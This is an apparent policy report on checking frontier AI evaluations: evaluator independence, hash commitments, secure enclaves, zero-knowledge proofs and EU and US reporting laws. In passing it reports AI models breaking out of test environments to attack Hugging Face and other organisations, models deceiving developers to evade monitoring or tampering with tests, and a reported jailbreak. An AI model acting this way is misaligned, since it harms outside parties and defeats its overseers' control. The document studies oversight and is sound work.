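Other business ties may be stronger. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its products to companies, and NPR noted that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its position is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, even if its research is excellent. thezvi also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

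People also move between evaluators and developers. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a laboratory may go easy on it, and one who has just left a laboratory may be reviewing former colleagues' work, or their own. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions. Developers worry more about evaluators taking secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion in October included having employees watch evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets, but fewer people can catch the team's mistakes.

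Employees need some independence too. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly over how they had shared information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a good objection in its title. A developer could truthfully advertise that outsiders had spent months in its offices, and the public would learn nothing about its models from that. The outsiders might have asked the wrong questions or had no method for answering the right ones.

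The amount of material to review makes this worse. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell may be too pessimistic, since six people can check a few important claims well, but they would have to choose those claims carefully and tell readers what they had left out.

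Apollo's plan is a promising example. It starts from four claims that evidence could count against, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer and that the reasoning behind any such subversion would be detectable. A reader can judge a conclusion about one of these claims much more easily than a general statement that the evaluators had deep access and found the company cooperative. Apollo has also promised to list the questions it could not assess.

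### Do companies act on the findings?

Most findings by outside evaluators have no visible effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports on frontier models from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 1,120 findings and classified 211 as unfavorable results that might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of those (86 percent) the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

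The 86 percent figure may include findings that companies acted on without saying so. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company publicly said it was responding to the finding. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57 percent instead of 14. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer, which is a serious problem because a regulator can't rely on a fix it doesn't know about.

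In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and then report regularly on its progress. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board or another oversight body. Evaluators would also need to return and test the fixes. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards over the summer, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October.

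## Can a result be checked without revealing the model or the test?

Embedded evaluators see a developer's secrets and promise to keep them, but some secrets are too valuable to entrust to a promise. Developers rarely share a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying and without safeguards. Testers with private questions don't want to share them either, because the developer might train on them, perhaps by accident. But the model has to be run on the questions to get a score, which requires both the weights and the questions.

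The tester usually takes the risk, sending its questions to the developer's servers as readable text and relying on a promise that the developer won't keep them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) accept that such promises have long kept test questions confidential, but note that a promise can't prevent an accidental leak. They know of no developer that has given an outside tester a copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep the test questions private. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since the tester can download them.

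### Committing to a file in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" becomes a 64-character string that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" becomes one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash. So a tester can publish the hash of its question set in January, run the test in June and show the questions to a reviewer in July. The reviewer hashes the file again, and if the strings match, the tester hasn't changed the file since January. A developer can publish the hash of a model's weights for the same purpose.

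Hashing alone doesn't hide a short secret, because anyone can hash every possible value and look for a match. Suppose a developer wants to register a pass mark before a test but keep it private until afterwards. If the pass mark is a whole percentage, there are only 101 values to try. The developer therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveals both the file and the number after the test.

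Developers could make more use of hash commitments, which take almost no effort. A developer that doesn't want to publish its threshold before a test could at least publish a hash of it.

A developer could publish ten hashes for ten different thresholds and later reveal only the one that suits the result, so readers need to know that the developer published only one. A hash also doesn't show that anyone ran the test. It doesn't show how much a file has changed either, because rounding a single weight changes the hash as completely as replacing the whole model.

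### A computer that its owner can't look into

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is meant to be unable to read. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties who don't trust each other can use one:

1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
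2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who physically inspects the memory finds only scrambled data.
3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes together with a public key that the enclave has just created. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The developer and the tester each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. Each also supplies a random number that the attestation must include, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.
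5. Each party sends its files over a channel that only this enclave can decrypt.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed output and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The fourth step is hard because a hash identifies a program only if someone has read the source code and rebuilt the program from it, bit for bit. Without that, the attestation shows that some fixed program is running, but not what it does. The two parties can leave the rebuilding to an expert they trust, and one honest expert can expose a substituted program by publishing the mismatch.

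In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves could not use a GPU, so the model ran at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU without an enclave. At that speed, a 73-million-token attempt at Zero Energy would take about 15 months, although the actual time would be shorter because models process input faster than they generate output.

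The prototype was also expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that is for the processor without an enclave.

Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The enclave can attest that the compressed model came from the original, and they think this lets a developer convince others that auditing the compressed model is a valid approximation of auditing the original. That seems too generous for tests of dangerous abilities, because the original may succeed at tasks the compressed model fails.

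Newer hardware should remove most of this overhead. Nvidia's H100 GPU can work as part of an enclave, and Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5 percent. They took this figure from Nvidia and did not publish their own measurement.

### The double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 27, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its private models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an enclave. The model was small and from a generation that Google had already replaced. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, which were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

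The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted them and sent them to an enclave on Google's cloud, which used an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU. Google sent the model's weights to the enclave. AVERI then decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded them. PySyft, software made by the non-profit OpenMined, managed each side's files and approvals. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

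Each side may also have code it wants to keep secret, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. The design lets each side black out parts of its code as long as the software confirms that those parts use only approved operations. These can include harmless steps such as adding two lists of numbers, but not opening a network connection. Both sides must approve all the code before any of it runs.

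The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Google's code for running Gemini relied on private components that would have taken too much work to replace, so neither AVERI's inspection nor the automatic check could cover everything. AVERI knew this when it went ahead. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the process requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

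In theory, an enclave is safe because the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break it, and neither has much reason to. Here, Google was both the cloud company and the developer, and the enclave was supposed to keep the developer from seeing the prompts. Nothing suggests that Google abused its position. But AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal, and using another company's cloud would have made the demonstration stronger.

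Trask and colleagues' technical report on the pilot gives no scores, so the pilot demonstrates only the method. That is still an advance on 2024, when Anthropic and AISI tried an earlier version with the old GPT-2 model and five rows of biology data. The model and the data were both public, so neither side risked revealing anything secret.

Scaling the method up will be harder. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Trask and colleagues leave linking that many enclaves to future work. They report that the main bottleneck is now the time it takes lawyers to agree on terms and engineers to review code.

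They also speculate that enclaves could make tests of hacking ability more secure. If a model tampered with its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But the chip hashes software as it loads, so someone would have to add repeated checks to catch a change the model made later.

Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for the developer to fix safety problems the test reveals, or to object that a question was unfair. OpenAI fixed one such problem after SecureBio found and reported that an early GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused a certain kind of dangerous request. Testers could disclose a few failed prompts and keep the rest secret, though they would have to replace the ones they disclosed.

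### Proof without special hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The method depends on results being much easier to check than to calculate. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying table *A* by table *B* gives table *C*, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications.

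In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut. The checker picks a random column of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and tests whether

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

This takes only three million multiplications. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. With a prime near two billion, that is about one chance in two billion.

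Freivalds' checker has to see the tables, which in a language model include the weights. Zero-knowledge systems run similar random checks on numbers that the developer has committed to but not shown. They add more randomness so that the proof reveals nothing else about those numbers.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no back-and-forth with the checker. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and converts the model into a fixed list of simple arithmetic operations. It runs the model on the test as usual, then proves that weights with that hash give those answers. It can publish all the answers with their proofs, or add another proof that reveals only the final score.

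South and colleagues demonstrated the method on several small models, including image classifiers and nanoGPT, a language model modeled on GPT-2. For a simple program that reads handwritten digits, the proofs totaled less than 100 megabytes. Applying the method to language models was much harder because each token needed its own proof.

This approach protects the weights but not the questions, since the developer has to see the questions to run the model. If the developer commits to a hash of its weights before the tester reveals the questions, it can't train the tested model on them. It could still train its next model on them, so the tester would need new questions each time.

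Proofs take much less time than they did in 2024. *Sable* (November 2026) compares several systems by the time they need per parameter and token. The table converts these rates into the time needed for 1,000 tokens.

| System | Model | Time to prove 1,000 tokens | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 6.5 minutes | Yes |
| *Sable* (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 15–24 seconds | Not yet |
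| FlashProve (2026) | A much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.56 seconds per billion parameters used | Yes |

Part of the improvement comes from differences in hardware. The systems also prove slightly different things, since zkLLM replaces some of the model's operations with approximations, while Sable reproduces every rounding step.

Suppose a frontier model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At FlashProve's rate, proving the answers to 500 questions of 500 tokens each would take one GPU about four hours, which is affordable. Proving one median Zero Energy run would take about 47 days. It would probably take far longer, because FlashProve's rate is for passages of 1,024 tokens and the work per token grows with length.

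In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimated that zero-knowledge proofs for AI models needed roughly five to ten more years of research, because the overhead at frontier scale was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. The November figures make that estimate look too pessimistic for short question-and-answer tests, but it may still be right for long tests of agents.

Some published figures are projections rather than measurements. *NanoZK* (2026) gives about two minutes for a proof of GPT-2 on 12 processors, and clearly labels this as a projection. The largest component its developers measured was a third as wide as GPT-2's.

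Proofs about training are also possible and could in principle show that a developer didn't train on a test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that the main proving work on 512 tokens took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion tokens of training text would take one machine about 8,000 years. Checking a random sample would be feasible, but it could easily miss a few hundred leaked questions.

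### Do customers get the tested model?

An attested test result applies to one model file, but the developer could sell access to a different one. Schnabl and colleagues therefore propose running the public service in an enclave too. When it starts, the enclave looks up the test result in a public log and compares the model's hash with the one recorded there. If they differ, it does not run. Each answer comes with a signed record that links the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the test score. A user who received a dangerous answer from a model that had passed its audit could take that record to a regulator.

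South and colleagues suggest spot checks instead, because proving every answer would cost too much. A customer or auditor picks an answer the service has already given, and the company must prove that the tested model could have produced it. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 5 percent of its answers, 59 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it did so for 1 percent, the same chance would require 299 checks. The company must not be able to predict which answers will be checked, and it has to keep the records needed for a proof. The proof also has to account for the partly random way language models choose words.

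Even if the weights match, the product may be different. Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for conversations with contractors for eleven months, and a hash of the weights would have been the same with the filters on or off. An attestation that covered the filters, the standing instructions and the tools would have exposed the change. But that attestation would change with every minor fix, and someone would have to decide each time whether the old test result still applied.

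The hash of a released system can differ from the hash of the tested one even if no one cheated. OpenAI says the public GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter protections than the version AISI tested, so a hash of the whole system should differ.

Customers of the leading closed models can't yet make any of these checks. Ansari examined the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none offered enclaves through the interface customers use. Three provided evaluation tools, but none of those three signed the results cryptographically. Ansari attributes these gaps more to the companies' product decisions than to missing technology, and thinks a regulator could require enclaves within two or three years.

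### What an attestation proves

| Question | Does an attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which software ran? | Yes, if someone has inspected the code and matched it to the hash |
| Which model file did it use? | Yes, through the hash of the weights |
| Which questions did the model get? | Yes, through the hash of the test, even if the questions stay secret |
| Did this run produce this score? | Yes, if the grading also took place in the enclave |
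| Is the test a good measure of the ability? | No; experts have to examine the questions |
| Did the testers draw out the model's best performance? | No; an enclave runs a weak prompt as faithfully as a good one |
| Do customers get the same model? | Only if the public service is attested too |
| Did the developer leave out worse results? | Only if every run goes into a public log |

The fourth row matters for the pilot because AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so a reader of any score would have had to trust their judgement. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave calculated and signed the score itself, which works well for multiple-choice questions but less well for answers that an expert has to judge.

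The last row matters because developers can choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the one that scored highest. All 27 scores could have had valid attestations.

### Whom readers still have to trust

Most people who rely on an attestation will never check a signature. Trask and colleagues hope for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which would spare users the details. The padlock also illustrates a limit, since it shows that a connection is encrypted but not that the website is honest.

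Every user of an enclave has to trust the chip maker. Someone could forge an attestation if a chip's secret numbers leaked or the maker mishandled the keys behind its certificates. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that this is less worrying than it sounds, because those layers are identical for every customer and a cloud company can't alter them to target one victim. In the Cambridge prototype, however, Amazon supplied both the cloud and the enclave technology, so it would not have needed another company's help to cheat.

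Researchers have also found attacks on enclaves, including some that infer secrets from side effects of the chip's activity. Users can reject attestations from versions with known flaws, but that doesn't recover weights or questions that have already leaked. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. A forger would then have to defeat every chip, but a thief could succeed by breaking into any one of them, and the developer has more to lose from theft than from forgery. Developers may therefore resist this for their best models. It would be an easy choice for open-weight models, which have no secret weights to steal.

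Zero-knowledge proofs replace trust in a chip maker with trust in the mathematics, which specialists can examine in public, and in the software that converts the model and checks the proof, which may have bugs. With either method, readers also depend on whoever wrote the questions and, if the questions stay secret, on the few people allowed to read them. A regulator could appoint its own expert to read the questions, as long as the tester trusts that expert not to leak them.

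## What must developers show to governments, and what can governments do with it?

A regulator can send its own expert to read secret test questions only if the parties agree or a law allows it. Four laws now require frontier developers to give governments evidence about their models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The AI Act describes only briefly what a developer must show, so the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 with the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

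The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They cover only catastrophic risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the laws list, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

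The table's state columns follow the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

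| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties: August 2025; enforcement: August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration: January 2027; frameworks and audits: January 2028 |
| Evidence owed | A safety framework, and a Model Report with test results, safeguards and the case for release | A safety framework; for each model, a summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California, with model summaries in machine-readable form, plus a yearly audit report |
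| Who receives it | The Commission's AI Office | The public; internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services | The public; internal-use summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; internal-use summaries go to the state emergency agency |
| When | By release | By release; internal-use summaries normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California; audit report within 30 days of the developer receiving it |
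| Deadline for serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Same as New York |
| What the public sees | A summary of the Model Report, in some cases | The framework and model summaries, but no incident reports or internal-use summaries | Same as California | Same as California, plus the redacted audit report |
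| What the developer may redact | From the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires | Trade secrets, and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law | Same as California | Same as California, even in the state's copy of the audit report |
| Who checks the evidence | The Commission, or experts it appoints | The state reviews incident reports; nobody has to check test results | Same as California, but the office can add reporting rules | An auditor hired by the developer |
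| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

### Who sees the full version?

In all three states, the developer decides what to black out. It must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without giving away the secret, and keep the full text for five years. But SB 53 doesn't entitle any official to read that text. If a developer hid a bad result by calling it a trade secret, California would need a reason to be suspicious, and then a lawsuit or some other legal power to find out.

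From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that no state had required this before. The auditor gets the unredacted documents and whatever else it reasonably needs, though the developer may make it read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the lead auditor signs the report.

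Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. That is fair, but the auditor verifies compliance, which is narrower than verifying what a model can do. A developer whose framework calls for a weak test could run it, report the result honestly and pass the audit. The auditor should still catch some false claims about capabilities, because it also checks compliance with a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

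State officials receive the audit report with the developer's redactions, and the same redactions apply if they ask for access to it. The law nevertheless exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one.

Few incidents have to be reported, though the reporting deadlines look strict. Under all three state laws, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't clearly meet any of these definitions. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen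 its AI safety laws*. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

A developer must publish a summary of a model's risks only when it releases the model, so OpenAI did not have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra. If its employees used the model, OpenAI should have sent California a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use, but the public has no right to see that summary.

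### The EU Model Report

A Model Report is closer to a safety case than to a system card. Under the Code of Practice, the developer must describe the model, give the results of its risk assessment, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also attach any reports by outside evaluators or explain why there are none. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 extra business days for the full report, as long as the developer submits an interim version on time.

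One of the most useful requirements is that the developer include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are enough to see what kind of test it was, but not to reliably find an occasional fault. If a broken tool spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would have a 41 percent chance of including a spoiled run, and thirty would have a 96 percent chance.

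The public gets much less information than the AI Office. A developer that has signed the code publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. Europeans therefore depend on the AI Office to read the full reports well. In California, the public can read the same summary of a model's tests as the state government.

### When the Commission runs its own tests

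Article 91 of the AI Act, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, then lets the AI Office test the model itself if the documents were insufficient to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

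*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the European Commission can demand, including source code, model weights, the machines that host the model and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission can specify a minimum speed, so a developer can't comply by offering a version too slow to test. It can also order the developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's activity. This protects the Commission's secret test questions much as an enclave would, except that the Commission has to trust the developer to obey or send someone to check.

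Since few officials could use such access well, the Commission may appoint outside experts. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It doesn't have to reject everyone with such a contract. A ban could exclude METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all have agreements with OpenAI.

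A developer that faces a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. It can see the documents behind those findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file, provided they don't share the secrets with the developer. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if there is initial evidence of a violation.

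These powers come with much larger fines than the American laws allow. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the European maximum is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum per violation.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By early December 2026, the Commission had used only the mildest of these powers against the two companies, which was to request information. Each company had received two requests, and the replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

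The Commission is asking about the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of three organisations. In Anthropic's case, a mistake by its testing partner Irregular gave Claude real internet access during what should have been a simulation. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since. Officials can judge many of the answers without being able to test a model.

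It is harder to say whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market. But Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them. If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission will have strong powers over models on sale but much weaker ones over models still in the laboratory, where these incidents began.

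### Testing and orders in Washington

The main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Developers give it access voluntarily, so it depends on them for which version it tests and how much time it gets.

The government can still act abruptly. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than try to sort customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

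Very little of the evidence is public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards, which National Law Review says limited tasks such as finding software flaws. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, cites a report that officials had found ways to bypass them. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), but this doesn't confirm the reason for the order. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had lifted the controls by July 1 without explaining them.

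As far as outsiders can tell, the government relied on a reported jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards. These accounts contain no prompts, success rate or comparison with other models, so the public saw no evidence for the claim. Officials could easily have supported it by showing Anthropic one working prompt in private. To judge whether the failure justified the order, one would also need to know what the jailbreak let people do that they couldn't do with other models. Anthropic called the problem narrow, but outsiders couldn't check that either. The order also fitted the reported danger poorly, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American.

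Zafar notes that the Pentagon had earlier labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. That is another reason to want the evidence, though it doesn't show that the order was improper. Under the European procedure, with its written findings and 21 days to reply, Anthropic would at least have learned what it had allegedly got wrong.

A voluntary process followed, in which government officials can review models before release. Early access may help them find a jailbreak before the public does, but a company can decline to take part.

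On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers each company is to have: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three.

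Trump called the accord morally binding, but PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that it has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. It also doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, without anyone outside knowing. The signatories do acknowledge in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

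### What can a regulator with few specialists do?

Suppose a developer reports that its new model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 20 percent of runs, and the regulator has three people who understand model testing. They can't repeat the developer's whole test program, but they can make it much riskier for the developer to submit a misleading report.

They could begin with a signed statement, which costs almost nothing. A senior officer of the company might have to confirm something like this:

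> The attached list covers every run of this test on every version of this model, including runs we stopped early or discarded. We set the threshold on March 3, before the first run. We know of no other result that would change a reasonable reader's conclusion.

The signed statement adds no evidence about the model, but it makes an incomplete list harder to excuse. The state laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An officer who had signed an incomplete list would have trouble using that exception.

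The regulator could then pick runs from the list at random and ask for the raw transcripts. The last few pages of a failed run may be enough to show why it failed. Even a generalist can recognise a refusal, a crashed program or an exhausted budget, and each would be a reason to doubt that the model lacks the ability. The AI Office can ask for transcripts under the AI Act, and an auditor in Illinois can ask for any that it reasonably needs. New York's office could probably write a rule that requires them, but SB 53 gives California no such power.

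Rerunning a sample would expose a large error. If the model's true success rate is 20 percent, the chance of nine or more successes in 20 runs is about 1 percent, so a regulator that saw nine would be entitled to an explanation. The check would take little effort, but it would miss a small error and repeat any weakness in the developer's prompts.

The regulator could find out whether better prompts would raise the score by commissioning its own test from a security firm, a university or a body such as AISI. Designing a test is usually harder than running it. Zero Energy took five months to build, but twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs on it cost about $2,000 in model use. A small regulator might therefore commission one or two good tests and share the cost with other governments. Of the four laws, only the AI Act explicitly lets a government run its own test on a model whose developer objects.

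### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how California should implement SB 53, defends the law's basic approach. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which the government can verify and use to write better laws later.

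So far the law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that, without a strong requirement for outside checks, California might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. An earlier California bill included third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it and SB 53 left the audits out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

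Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some early choices will matter for years, including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. It is too early to know how well the reporting works, since the state's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until 2027.

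Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two laws that California passed in September 2026. One requires AI auditors to register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest, and the other creates a voluntary state credential. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registration law, argued that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". But neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so they can still evaluate themselves. Illinois requires an audit but sets fewer conditions on who may carry it out, so the two states' rules would work better together.

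On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would go much further. They would have the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let officials order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on December 7 and that the incoming governor has promised to follow through.

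### Should reporting be mandatory?

The best argument for a legal duty is that no developer can hide a bad score by staying silent if every developer has to run a test and report the result. Voluntary reporting reveals least about the companies least willing to report. California's legislature gave this as a reason for SB 53, finding that some developers' reports were not consistent or sufficient. Officials who receive evidence regularly may also be less likely to act on a sudden alarm, as they seem to have done in June. The state laws provide only part of these benefits because they don't name any test that every developer has to run.

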